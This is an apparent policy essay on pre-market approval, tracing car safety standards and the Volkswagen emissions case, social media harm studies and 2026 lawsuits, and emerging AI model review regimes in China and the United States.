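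But few crashes result from defects. In a 2008 survey, the condition of the vehicle accounted for 2.4% of crashes, including those caused by worn tyres and brakes as well as manufacturing faults. Mashaw and Harfst put the cost of recalls at roughly $4 billion a year and found no solid evidence of an equivalent benefit. One statistical study suggested that a recall reduces a model's accidents by about 10%, but critics questioned whether it had ruled out other causes.

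Since about 2000 the agency has written more standards, largely for equipment that companies were already fitting or planning to fit, such as electronic stability control. Such rules make the slowest companies catch up but require nothing new from the leaders. The legal scholar Coglianese told a Senate hearing in 2013 that the data did not support claims of a slowdown in rulemaking and a surge in recalls. The rise in recalls is hard to dispute, but how far the agency retreated from rulemaking depends on whether one looks at the number of rules or their importance. Mashaw and Harfst base their argument on importance.

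### The Ford Pinto

Ford launched the Pinto in September 1970, a day after Chevrolet launched the rival Vega. Both companies wanted to win back buyers from Volkswagen and the Japanese makers. Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Ford developed it in about two years instead of the usual three and a half.

The Ford Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle. A rear-end collision could push the tank onto bolts on the axle housing and pull out the filler pipe, spilling petrol. Ford had seen the problem in crash tests. In a later lawsuit, engineers testified that changes costing about $15 a car would have protected the tank at considerably higher speeds.

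The Pinto met every federal standard in force. The fuel-tank standard covered only frontal collisions. The agency had proposed a rear-impact test in 1969, but Ford and other companies resisted it. The requirement eventually applied to 1977 models, and Ford modified the Pinto to pass, six model years after it could have made the change on its own.

In 1973 Ford prepared a cost-benefit analysis to oppose a proposed rule on rollovers. It calculated that preventing fuel fires would cost $11 a vehicle, or about $137 million for 12.5 million vehicles, and would save only about $49.5 million, counting each death as $200,000. The analysis covered all American cars and light trucks, but journalists presented it as a decision to let Pinto buyers burn. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He also found that the Pinto accounted for 1.9% of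 cars on the road and 1.9% of fatal accidents involving fire, though its record in rear-end fires was worse than average.

In 1978, in a lawsuit over a Pinto fire, a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A few months later NHTSA, which had counted 27 deaths in fires after rear-end collisions, made an initial finding of a defect, and Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars. By then Ford had sold most of the Pintos it ever made.

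### Whether the standards saved lives

The simplest measure is the number of people who die on the roads for every 100 million miles that Americans drive.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Average yearly change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9.35 | |
| 1961 | 4.92 | Down 4.2% |
| 1966 | 5.50 | Up 2.3% |
| 1981 | 3.17 | Down 3.6% |
| 2012 | 1.14 | Down 3.2% |

The rate fell by almost 80% after the 1966 law, but it had fallen slightly faster in the 15 years after the war. The law looks useless compared with the trend of the 1950s, but very successful compared with the trend of the early 1960s, when the rate was rising.

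NHTSA (2015) avoided this problem by estimating the effect of each kind of equipment separately. Its statistician Charles Kahane calculated that without belts, airbags and other safety technologies, 613,501 more people would have died between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts prevented more than 330,000 of these deaths, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

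The figure is an upper limit on what the standards achieved, because it includes equipment that companies fitted voluntarily or before a rule required it. Belts also save only people who wear them, and most Americans didn't until states began requiring it in the mid-1980s. By Kahane's estimate, the death rate would have fallen by more than 60% since 1966 even without any of the technologies, because adding the 27,621 lives saved to the roughly 33,800 deaths in 2012 gives a rate of about 2.1. Better roads, better emergency care and less drunk driving are likely reasons.

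Peltzman, who had published a study of the 1962 drug law two years earlier, argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the standards had saved no lives overall. He fitted an equation to the years before the law, using factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the number of young drivers, and found that deaths after 1965 were about as high as it predicted. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the standards, but Peltzman replied that people who feel safer drive faster or less carefully. His yearly figures suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

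The mechanism is plausible, and Kahane's method can't rule it out, because it assumes that people drive the same way whatever equipment they have. But Peltzman's result, like his estimate for drugs, depends on a prediction from fewer than 20 annual figures. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that a different mathematical form of his equation implied that the standards saved lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) tested the idea more directly, using the different dates on which states introduced seat-belt laws. They found that deaths inside cars fell as more people wore belts, though by less than NHTSA had assumed, and that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise significantly. Drivers may offset part of the gain from safer cars, but the later evidence makes a complete offset unlikely.

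### Type approval in Europe and Volkswagen's software

European countries do require pre-market approval for cars. In the European Union a maker submits a new model to a national authority, and a recognised laboratory tests it or watches the maker test it. If the authority grants type approval, the maker can sell identical cars throughout the Union.

It is hard to tell whether this makes European cars safer, since roads, speeds and drinking habits differ. In 2015 a team led by the University of Michigan compared injuries in cars built to each set of rules. European cars did better in front and side collisions, and American cars did better in rollovers. That looks more like a difference in emphasis between the two sets of standards than an advantage of approval.

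Exhaust emissions provide a better test of pre-market approval, because both the United States and Europe require approval for them. In the United States, a maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. The EPA relies mostly on the company's own test results and repeats some of the tests.

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in America, but its engineers couldn't meet the limit on nitrogen oxides at an acceptable cost and performance. From the 2009 model year, they used software that detected the official test from signals such as steering wheel position. The car ran its emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where it could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount. The company sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide, including nearly half a million with this engine in the United States.

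Neither gate detected it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show Europeans how clean American diesels were, as it expected them to be, and paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure their emissions on the road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The company gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after the EPA and California made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the results.

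The approval test therefore failed, but refusing approval worked because it left Volkswagen with new cars it couldn't sell. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion. Europe added on-road emission tests from 2017, which are much harder for software to recognise.

### The four measures

The 1966 law did not delay launches because it did not require approval before sale. Ford launched the Pinto three years after the first standards, and brought it to market faster than most cars launched before the standards. Emissions approval, however, could hold up a car, as it did with Volkswagen's 2016 diesels.

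Companies had to show that their cars met each standard, but they had little reason to address hazards the standards didn't cover. Ford had already tested the Pinto for rear impacts but failed to act on the results. Volkswagen's case is worse, because the emissions test was fixed and predictable, which let the company build a car that ran clean only in the laboratory.

The law didn't reduce the reward for being first to market, but that reward was smaller than the carmakers' haste suggests. The Corvair went on sale a week before the Falcon, and the Falcon still easily outsold it. A standard could still remove the disadvantage of being the only careful company, which Ford had feared since 1956, by requiring every company to fit the same equipment at the same time.

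Cars now kill far fewer people per mile, and safety equipment probably accounts for a substantial minority of the improvement. Standards contributed to that share, especially by putting belts in every car before most buyers wanted them. Regulation was slow, though. NHTSA first proposed requiring passive restraints in 1969, and the law did not require airbags in all new cars until the late 1990s.

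## Social media: products launched without any review

American carmakers must certify that their cars meet published standards, but the United States set no safety standards for social media. Section 230, a 1996 law, also protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. A company could launch a service, or change one that a billion people used, without telling any regulator. European and British law now requires platforms to assess the risks of some changes beforehand. American juries have begun to hold companies liable for how they designed their apps.

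### Copying Snapchat and TikTok

Snapchat introduced Stories, collections of photos and videos that disappear after 24 hours, in October 2013. Instagram, which Facebook had bought in 2012, launched a nearly identical feature with the same name in August 2016. Kevin Systrom, Instagram's co-founder, gave Snapchat the credit. By April 2017 Instagram Stories had 200 million daily users, more than Snapchat had in total.

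TikTok went further by filling its main feed with short videos that an algorithm picked from the entire platform, not just from accounts the user followed. Facebook's first imitation, an app called Lasso, failed. India banned TikTok at the end of June 2020, and nine days later Instagram launched its own short-video feature, Reels, there. It extended Reels to more than 50 countries in August, and YouTube began testing Shorts in India in September. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Amnesty International researcher Dittmer (2026) blames TikTok for leading the whole industry away from real-world connections and towards algorithmic feeds.

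Being first mattered less here than in the worked example, because a follower with a large audience could overtake the pioneer. Instagram took almost three years to copy Snapchat's Stories and still overtook it, so it could have spent a few months studying the feature's effects on teenagers without losing much. The companies constantly tested features by showing different versions to different users, but mostly to learn which version people used more.

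### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that were likely to start conversations between friends. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the change would be better for users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that the company had also been worried about a fall in comments and shares during 2017. Facebook's new formula gave one point to a like, five to a plain reshare and 30 to a substantial comment.

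Facebook's researchers later found that the formula rewarded outrage. Political parties in Europe told the company that they were posting more negative material because it spread further. Staff proposed removing an extra boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains, and Facebook did so for political and health posts. A manager wrote in April 2020 that Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the fix if it meant a significant loss of interactions. In response to the Journal's report, the company said that political divisions were much older than Facebook.

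An experiment during the 2020 election offers the company some support. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed in date order for three months and found that they spent less time on the site but became no less polarised. However, the experiment couldn't show how ranking influences what parties post, because everyone else's feed stayed the same.

### Internal research and court exhibits

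In 2019 Instagram researchers told colleagues that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, but the figure referred only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. When Facebook published the slides in 2021, it pointed out that on 11 other problems, such as loneliness, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The researchers had asked teenagers for their opinions, which is a weak way to measure an effect, but the results should have prompted a better study.

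Emails that Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit show a clearer decision. Instagram had temporarily removed camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and in 2020 Zuckerberg decided to allow most of them again, citing demand from users and a lack of evidence of harm. A vice-president replied that she would support him but thought it was the wrong call given the risks. Under pre-market approval, a lack of evidence of harm would not have been enough, because the company would have had to show that the filters were safe.

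At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer showed Zuckerberg emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he set goals to increase time spent on the app by double-digit percentages, Reuters reported. Zuckerberg said the company had since changed its approach.

Other accusations rest on plaintiffs' descriptions of documents that few outsiders have seen in full. In a filing made public in November 2025, school districts and other plaintiffs alleged that Instagram's researchers recommended making all teenagers' accounts private in 2019, and that Meta, then called Facebook, did not do so after its growth team predicted a loss of 1.5 million teenage users a year. Meta made new accounts private by default for under-16s in 2021 and extended this to all teenagers in 2024. The plaintiffs also alleged that Meta abandoned a 2020 study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less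 depression and anxiety. Meta says the study's method was flawed and that the plaintiffs quote its staff selectively.

### Evidence of harm

The most informative study of a whole community comes from Facebook's early years. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006, spreading gradually across American colleges in between. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates it reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. They used difference-in-differences, as Rogers did for medical devices, with colleges that didn't yet have Facebook as the comparison group.

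Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move the median student to about the 53rd percentile. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to 22% of the effect of losing a job, or to a two-percentage-point rise in depression among students, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was largest among students whose age, sex and similar traits made them most vulnerable, and more of these students were diagnosed with depression and took antidepressants.

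The most likely mechanism is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. The effect was stronger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to fraternities or sororities. After Facebook arrived, students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their use of other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time.

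The method assumes that colleges that got Facebook early and late would otherwise have followed similar trends. To check this, the researchers also compared students at the same college and in the same survey whose access had lasted for different lengths of time. The harm seemed to grow with exposure over as much as two and a half years. But the data are mostly self-reported and predate Instagram, TikTok and most of Facebook's current features.

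Hunt Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to stop using the platform for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). A larger team led by Allcott repeated the experiment with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election. The results are similar in size.

| Study | Comparison | Result, in standard deviations |
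|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Colleges with and without Facebook, 2004–06 | Mental health 0.085 worse with Facebook |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 experiment | Quitting Facebook for four weeks | Well-being 0.09 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 experiment | Quitting for six weeks | Emotional state 0.06 better without Facebook, 0.04 without Instagram |

The dispute is partly about what a small average effect means. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated in 2019 that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that many of those experiments lasted a week or less, a period when people who quit may still be in withdrawal.

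Haidt also argues that one person who quits doesn't escape the harm, because their friends are all still online. Braghieri and colleagues studied whole colleges for this reason. Their estimate is no larger than the 2018 one from individuals, but the studies' measures and age groups differ too much to settle the question. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found better support in 2023. College students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to give it up. Like the firms in the worked example, they preferred an outcome that none of them could reach alone.

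### The trials of 2026

Thousands of individuals, school districts and governments have sued social media companies, and judges have picked a few test cases to try first. In the first to reach a Los Angeles jury, a 20-year-old woman blamed Instagram and YouTube for her mental illness. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by challenging the design of the apps rather than the posts on them. On 25 March, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owed 70%, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, so the verdict could still be overturned.

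The jury decided whether the apps had been a substantial factor in one woman's illness, which studies of average effects can't show. If Facebook raised the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, 25 of every 27 depressed students would have been depressed without it, so each plaintiff has to prove the link from her own history.

The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million over child exploitation and teenagers' mental health. The combined penalty for harm to children there reached $942 million, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a separate $25 billion penalty over data privacy, and Meta says it will appeal.

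The companies have since avoided verdicts in the other Los Angeles test cases. One plaintiff settled with three companies and dropped her claims against Meta. Two more had settled with all the companies by 2 November, two days before opening statements. Settling also keeps the companies' executives off the witness stand and their internal documents out of public view.

The largest settlement was with state governments. In August, several days into a trial and a day after the head of Instagram testified, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives the amount as $17.1 billion, while news agencies put it at about $18 billion. Of this, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to *Snapchat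 settles with two teens during trial* (2026). This condition makes it more likely that all four companies will face the same limits. But even the full amount is only about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, and the settlement came 16 years after Instagram's launch.

### Risk assessments before launch

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes closer to pre-market approval. A platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks of its service every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. Before launching a new feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, it must also assess the feature and send the European Commission a report, but it does not need the Commission's approval. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and can order urgent measures while it investigates.

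In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave adults points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and users could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers or gift cards (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). TikTok had not sent the European Commission a risk assessment. On 17 April the Commission gave it 24 hours to produce one, then extended the deadline, which TikTok also missed. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, demanded "compelling proof" of safety, the kind of proof a drug regulator demands before a sale.

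TikTok suspended the scheme two days later. In August it promised never to bring the scheme back to the EU, and the Commission made that promise binding 105 days after opening the case, according to *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). Silicon UK's *TikTok Withdraws Rewards Programme From EU After DSA Probe* reported that TikTok did not concede that it had broken the law. The law worked quickly, but only after launch, and on an optional scheme in two countries that TikTok could drop without changing its main product.

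In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, formerly Twitter, could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok as a risk, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission is investigating whether X should have sent it a separate report before adding Grok's functions, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle objects that self-assessment does little good if the platform can choose which of its services to assess.

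The audits don't fill the gap. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that many auditors declined to judge the areas that regulators were investigating. TikTok's auditor, for example, gave no opinion on its protection of minors. Pornhub's auditor rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks.

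Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires a service to carry out a new risk assessment before making any significant change to its design or operation. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue but does not approve changes in advance. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X, partly over whether the company had carried out the required assessment. In an earlier case under British data-protection law, the privacy regulator warned Snap that it might not have properly assessed the risks to children from My AI, a chatbot it added to Snapchat in 2023. The chatbot stayed available throughout the case, which the regulator closed in 2024 without a penalty after Snap produced a fuller assessment.

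### Whether a gate could have caught the harm

Facebook was a student project when it launched in 2004, and no regulator then would have thought to ask about depression. Requiring approval for every new website would have stopped thousands of harmless ones, while requiring it only above a certain size would have come too late for Facebook. The European Commission put Facebook on its list of very large platforms in 2023, 19 years after it launched. A size threshold makes more sense for new features from established companies, since Reels and TikTok Lite both came from companies that already had huge audiences.

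Instagram can enrol enough users for a trial in minutes, since about 2,200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.085 standard deviations. But some of the harm may pass between friends, so researchers would have to give the feature to whole colleges or towns and withhold it from others. Facebook did almost exactly this in 2004–06, though nobody measured the results at the time. A regulator could require a company to release a major feature in stages and survey users' mental health as the feature spreads. If the effect grows over two years or more, however, a six-month trial would underestimate it, much as the short trials of Vioxx missed its heart risk.

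Feeds also change after launch. Facebook was 13 years old when it changed its ranking formula, so an approval at launch would have covered a different product. On 6 November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to assess or reduce the risk that its feed draws people into streams of harmful videos. TikTok rejects the finding. The Commission suggested that TikTok regularly test its algorithm and stop using viewing time to choose videos, according to Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*. Both suggestions resemble car safety standards, which apply to every version of a car.

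### The four measures

Risk-assessment duties have had little visible effect on launch dates. TikTok Lite and Grok both launched without waiting for a report. Meta delayed the launch of Threads, its rival to Twitter, in the European Union by five months in 2023, but seemingly because of new competition and data rules. Companies may also have dropped ideas because they expected trouble, though outsiders would rarely hear of those.

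The companies now write more about risk than they did before 2023. Google's 2026 assessment, for example, added the risk that users will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But the law lets each company choose its own method, and an auditor can accept a written assessment even if the company has run no experiments on users' health.

Copying reduced the reward for being first more than regulation did. This didn't slow the companies down, because apps such as TikTok and Instagram competed for users' time, and each company had to match its rivals' most absorbing features.

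The clearest case of these rules preventing harm is the rewards scheme, which the Commission limited to a few weeks in two countries. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok had reached hundreds of millions of teenagers before any such rule existed. A long delay would also have deprived people of something they valued, since the typical participant in the 2018 experiment wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. That figure may exaggerate the benefit because, as Bursztyn's study of students shows, people value these platforms partly to avoid being left out.

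## Gates already tried or drafted for AI models

Europe makes large platforms report on the risks of a new feature but doesn't make them wait for a response before launching it. Since 15 August 2023, China has required companies to pass a government security review before opening a chatbot to the public. The United States has no such law, yet in June 2026 its government got one AI company to withdraw two models and another to postpone a launch. By December, members of Congress had several bills that would turn this improvised control into law.

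### China's registration system

China's rules come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. Providers must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithm for any service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers almost any public chatbot. An April 2023 draft also covered research and development, but the final version exempts companies that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which others can download and run), without registering it.

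In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in detail. A national standard with much the same approach followed in 2025.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
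| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The first group of risks on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A model that refuses every question about Chinese history or politics would fail the last test in the table. The committee also told developers to watch for long-term risks, such as models that deceive people or help make weapons, but it set no test for them.

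The company sends its results to the provincial internet office, which can test the service itself before passing the application to the national regulator. Chinese lawyers generally tell clients to allow around three to six months for the process. In July 2024 the Financial Times described a company in Hangzhou that failed on its first attempt and got no clear explanation. It asked other companies what they had done, adjusted its model and passed on its second attempt, months after it had started.

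The regulator had registered 117 services by March 2024, 302 by the end of that year and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Apps built on a registered model go through a simpler local procedure instead, and hundreds have done so.

### Whether registration slowed Chinese developers

The clearest delay came at the beginning. Baidu, the search company, presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but could offer it only by invitation until 31 August, when the regulator let the first group of companies open their chatbots to everyone. The delay was significant, since ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in about two months. But ChatGPT was not officially available in China, and Baidu's domestic rivals were waiting too.

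There has been little sign since then that the system has held back Chinese models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one, in a ranking based on users' votes, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and added the model to its own app on the same day, so a company with a registered service doesn't always have to wait months to release a new model.

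This is weak evidence that registration doesn't slow developers. Chinese developers also faced American restrictions on advanced chips, and nobody knows how far they would have got without either burden. The exemption for research probably matters most, because developers compete largely on the quality of their models and registration is required only before a finished model is released to the Chinese public.

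China's approval system may have slowed foreign companies more than Chinese ones. Apple planned to use Alibaba's models to offer AI features on iPhones in China, and the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the regulator was holding up approval amid the trade war with the United States. A regulator that doesn't have to explain its delays can use them for purposes other than safety.

### From Hassett's remark to an executive order

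In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves new medicines. The tech industry and other parts of the White House resisted, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Officials were worried about cybersecurity. In April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and it had given access only to selected partners.

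President Trump had an order ready but withdrew it on 21 May, the opinion site American Courant reported. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* described it as almost identical to a leaked version of the abandoned draft, except that it cut the government review period from 90 days to 30.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design the following process:

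1. The government develops classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model they are working on would qualify.
3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
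4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order doesn't say what the government may do if it dislikes what it finds. If officials have not finished after 30 days, the company can go ahead, as a drug company could under the 1938 law if the FDA did not object in time.

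Under the order, the 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, though news reports usually described them as the time before public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with those partners before the public gets it, and the first company to go through the process had to wait at this second stage.

CSIS thought the order took an even lighter touch than the draft, while *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said it laid the groundwork for a licensing system. Within ten days, the second interpretation looked more accurate.

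### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic had just released two models, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to order Anthropic to suspend access to both. The order covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. It presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

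The government said it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, which means bypassing the safeguards that stop it from giving dangerous help. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that other models on the market posed the same risks, and that the jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

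Two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law requiring qualified outsiders to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government published no such test to support its action against Anthropic. The action was a recall, since Fable 5 was already on sale. But a recall without published criteria can work like a gate for the next company, which has to guess what will trigger another one.

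### GPT-5.6

That company, OpenAI, planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but the administration asked it to stagger the launch and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI agreed and opened the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved, but said that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could again offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Fable 5 was still unavailable.

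On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. The government had therefore delayed the launch by at least 12 days. Neither side published what officials tested in that time or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

### Review in practice by December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, says in passing that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. It gives no evidence for this claim, which is partly right.

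The case for it rests mostly on the events of June and July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed to wait because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that officials were now choosing which organisations got early access to new models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves.

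A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases by private companies. That is legally correct, since no statute requires a company to apply and the June order creates no penalty for ignoring it. In early August, the administration finished the framework that the order called for but kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same in mid-October. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so his two pieces count as one critic. He points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers.

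*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had seen the framework while most open-source developers had not. A small developer that can't read the rules may face a longer review than its larger rivals, as device makers did before the FDA published its criteria.

The government also has little capacity to test. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Spanish, reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. It has stopped publishing its reports on particular models, and two former officials said that the White House recently asked the centre to report to it informally. In 2014, the FDA's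 drug centre received 76 times the AI centre's annual budget from drug companies' fees alone.

I think the administration had an informal veto by the summer, based on its export powers and the companies' fear of them. It is unclear whether it used that veto later in the year. Public accounts of the big releases in September mostly describe the companies' own precautions, though the companies may also have talked privately with officials. Approval regulation also needs a test that a company must pass, and only the government and a few companies know what the test is.

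### The White House accord

In September the administration moved towards letting companies supervise themselves. On the 29th Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), written by a law firm, it has four layers:

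- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor
- a committee of the board to review compliance

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that each company is to set up its team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum controls in place and have convened its board committee by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The accord doesn't require an auditor to finish before a model goes on sale, and nobody can enforce it. Trump has called this "self-policing" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

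The accord covers what companies do inside their laboratories, which the promise between the two firms in the worked example does not. But a company that breaks the accord faces only embarrassment and perhaps the anger of an administration that has already taken one company's models off the market.

### Bills before Congress

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January. Trump can veto its bills, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

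The proposals differ in who tests a model and in who can stop it.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act (House discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Before internal or external use; most rules start after 18 months |
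| FRONTIER Act (House, revised) | Licensed independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department, by emergency order | Safety report by the time of release, in the July version |
| Senate draft of September | The developer supplies proof of reasonable care | The federal government | When the Commerce Secretary asks |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | No test before release | The Department of Homeland Security | After an incident, which the company must report within 15 days |
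| National AI Charter Act (House outline) | Government testing facilities | Federal authorities | High-risk systems need approval before release |
| AI Threat Prevention Act (campaign group's draft) | Independent testers | The law itself bans the most dangerous systems | Before use or deployment |

Only the MONITOR Act and the charter proposal would clearly create a pre-market gate for AI models like the FDA's for drugs. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in early December. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter proposal goes well beyond testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's permission to operate, renewed every ten years.

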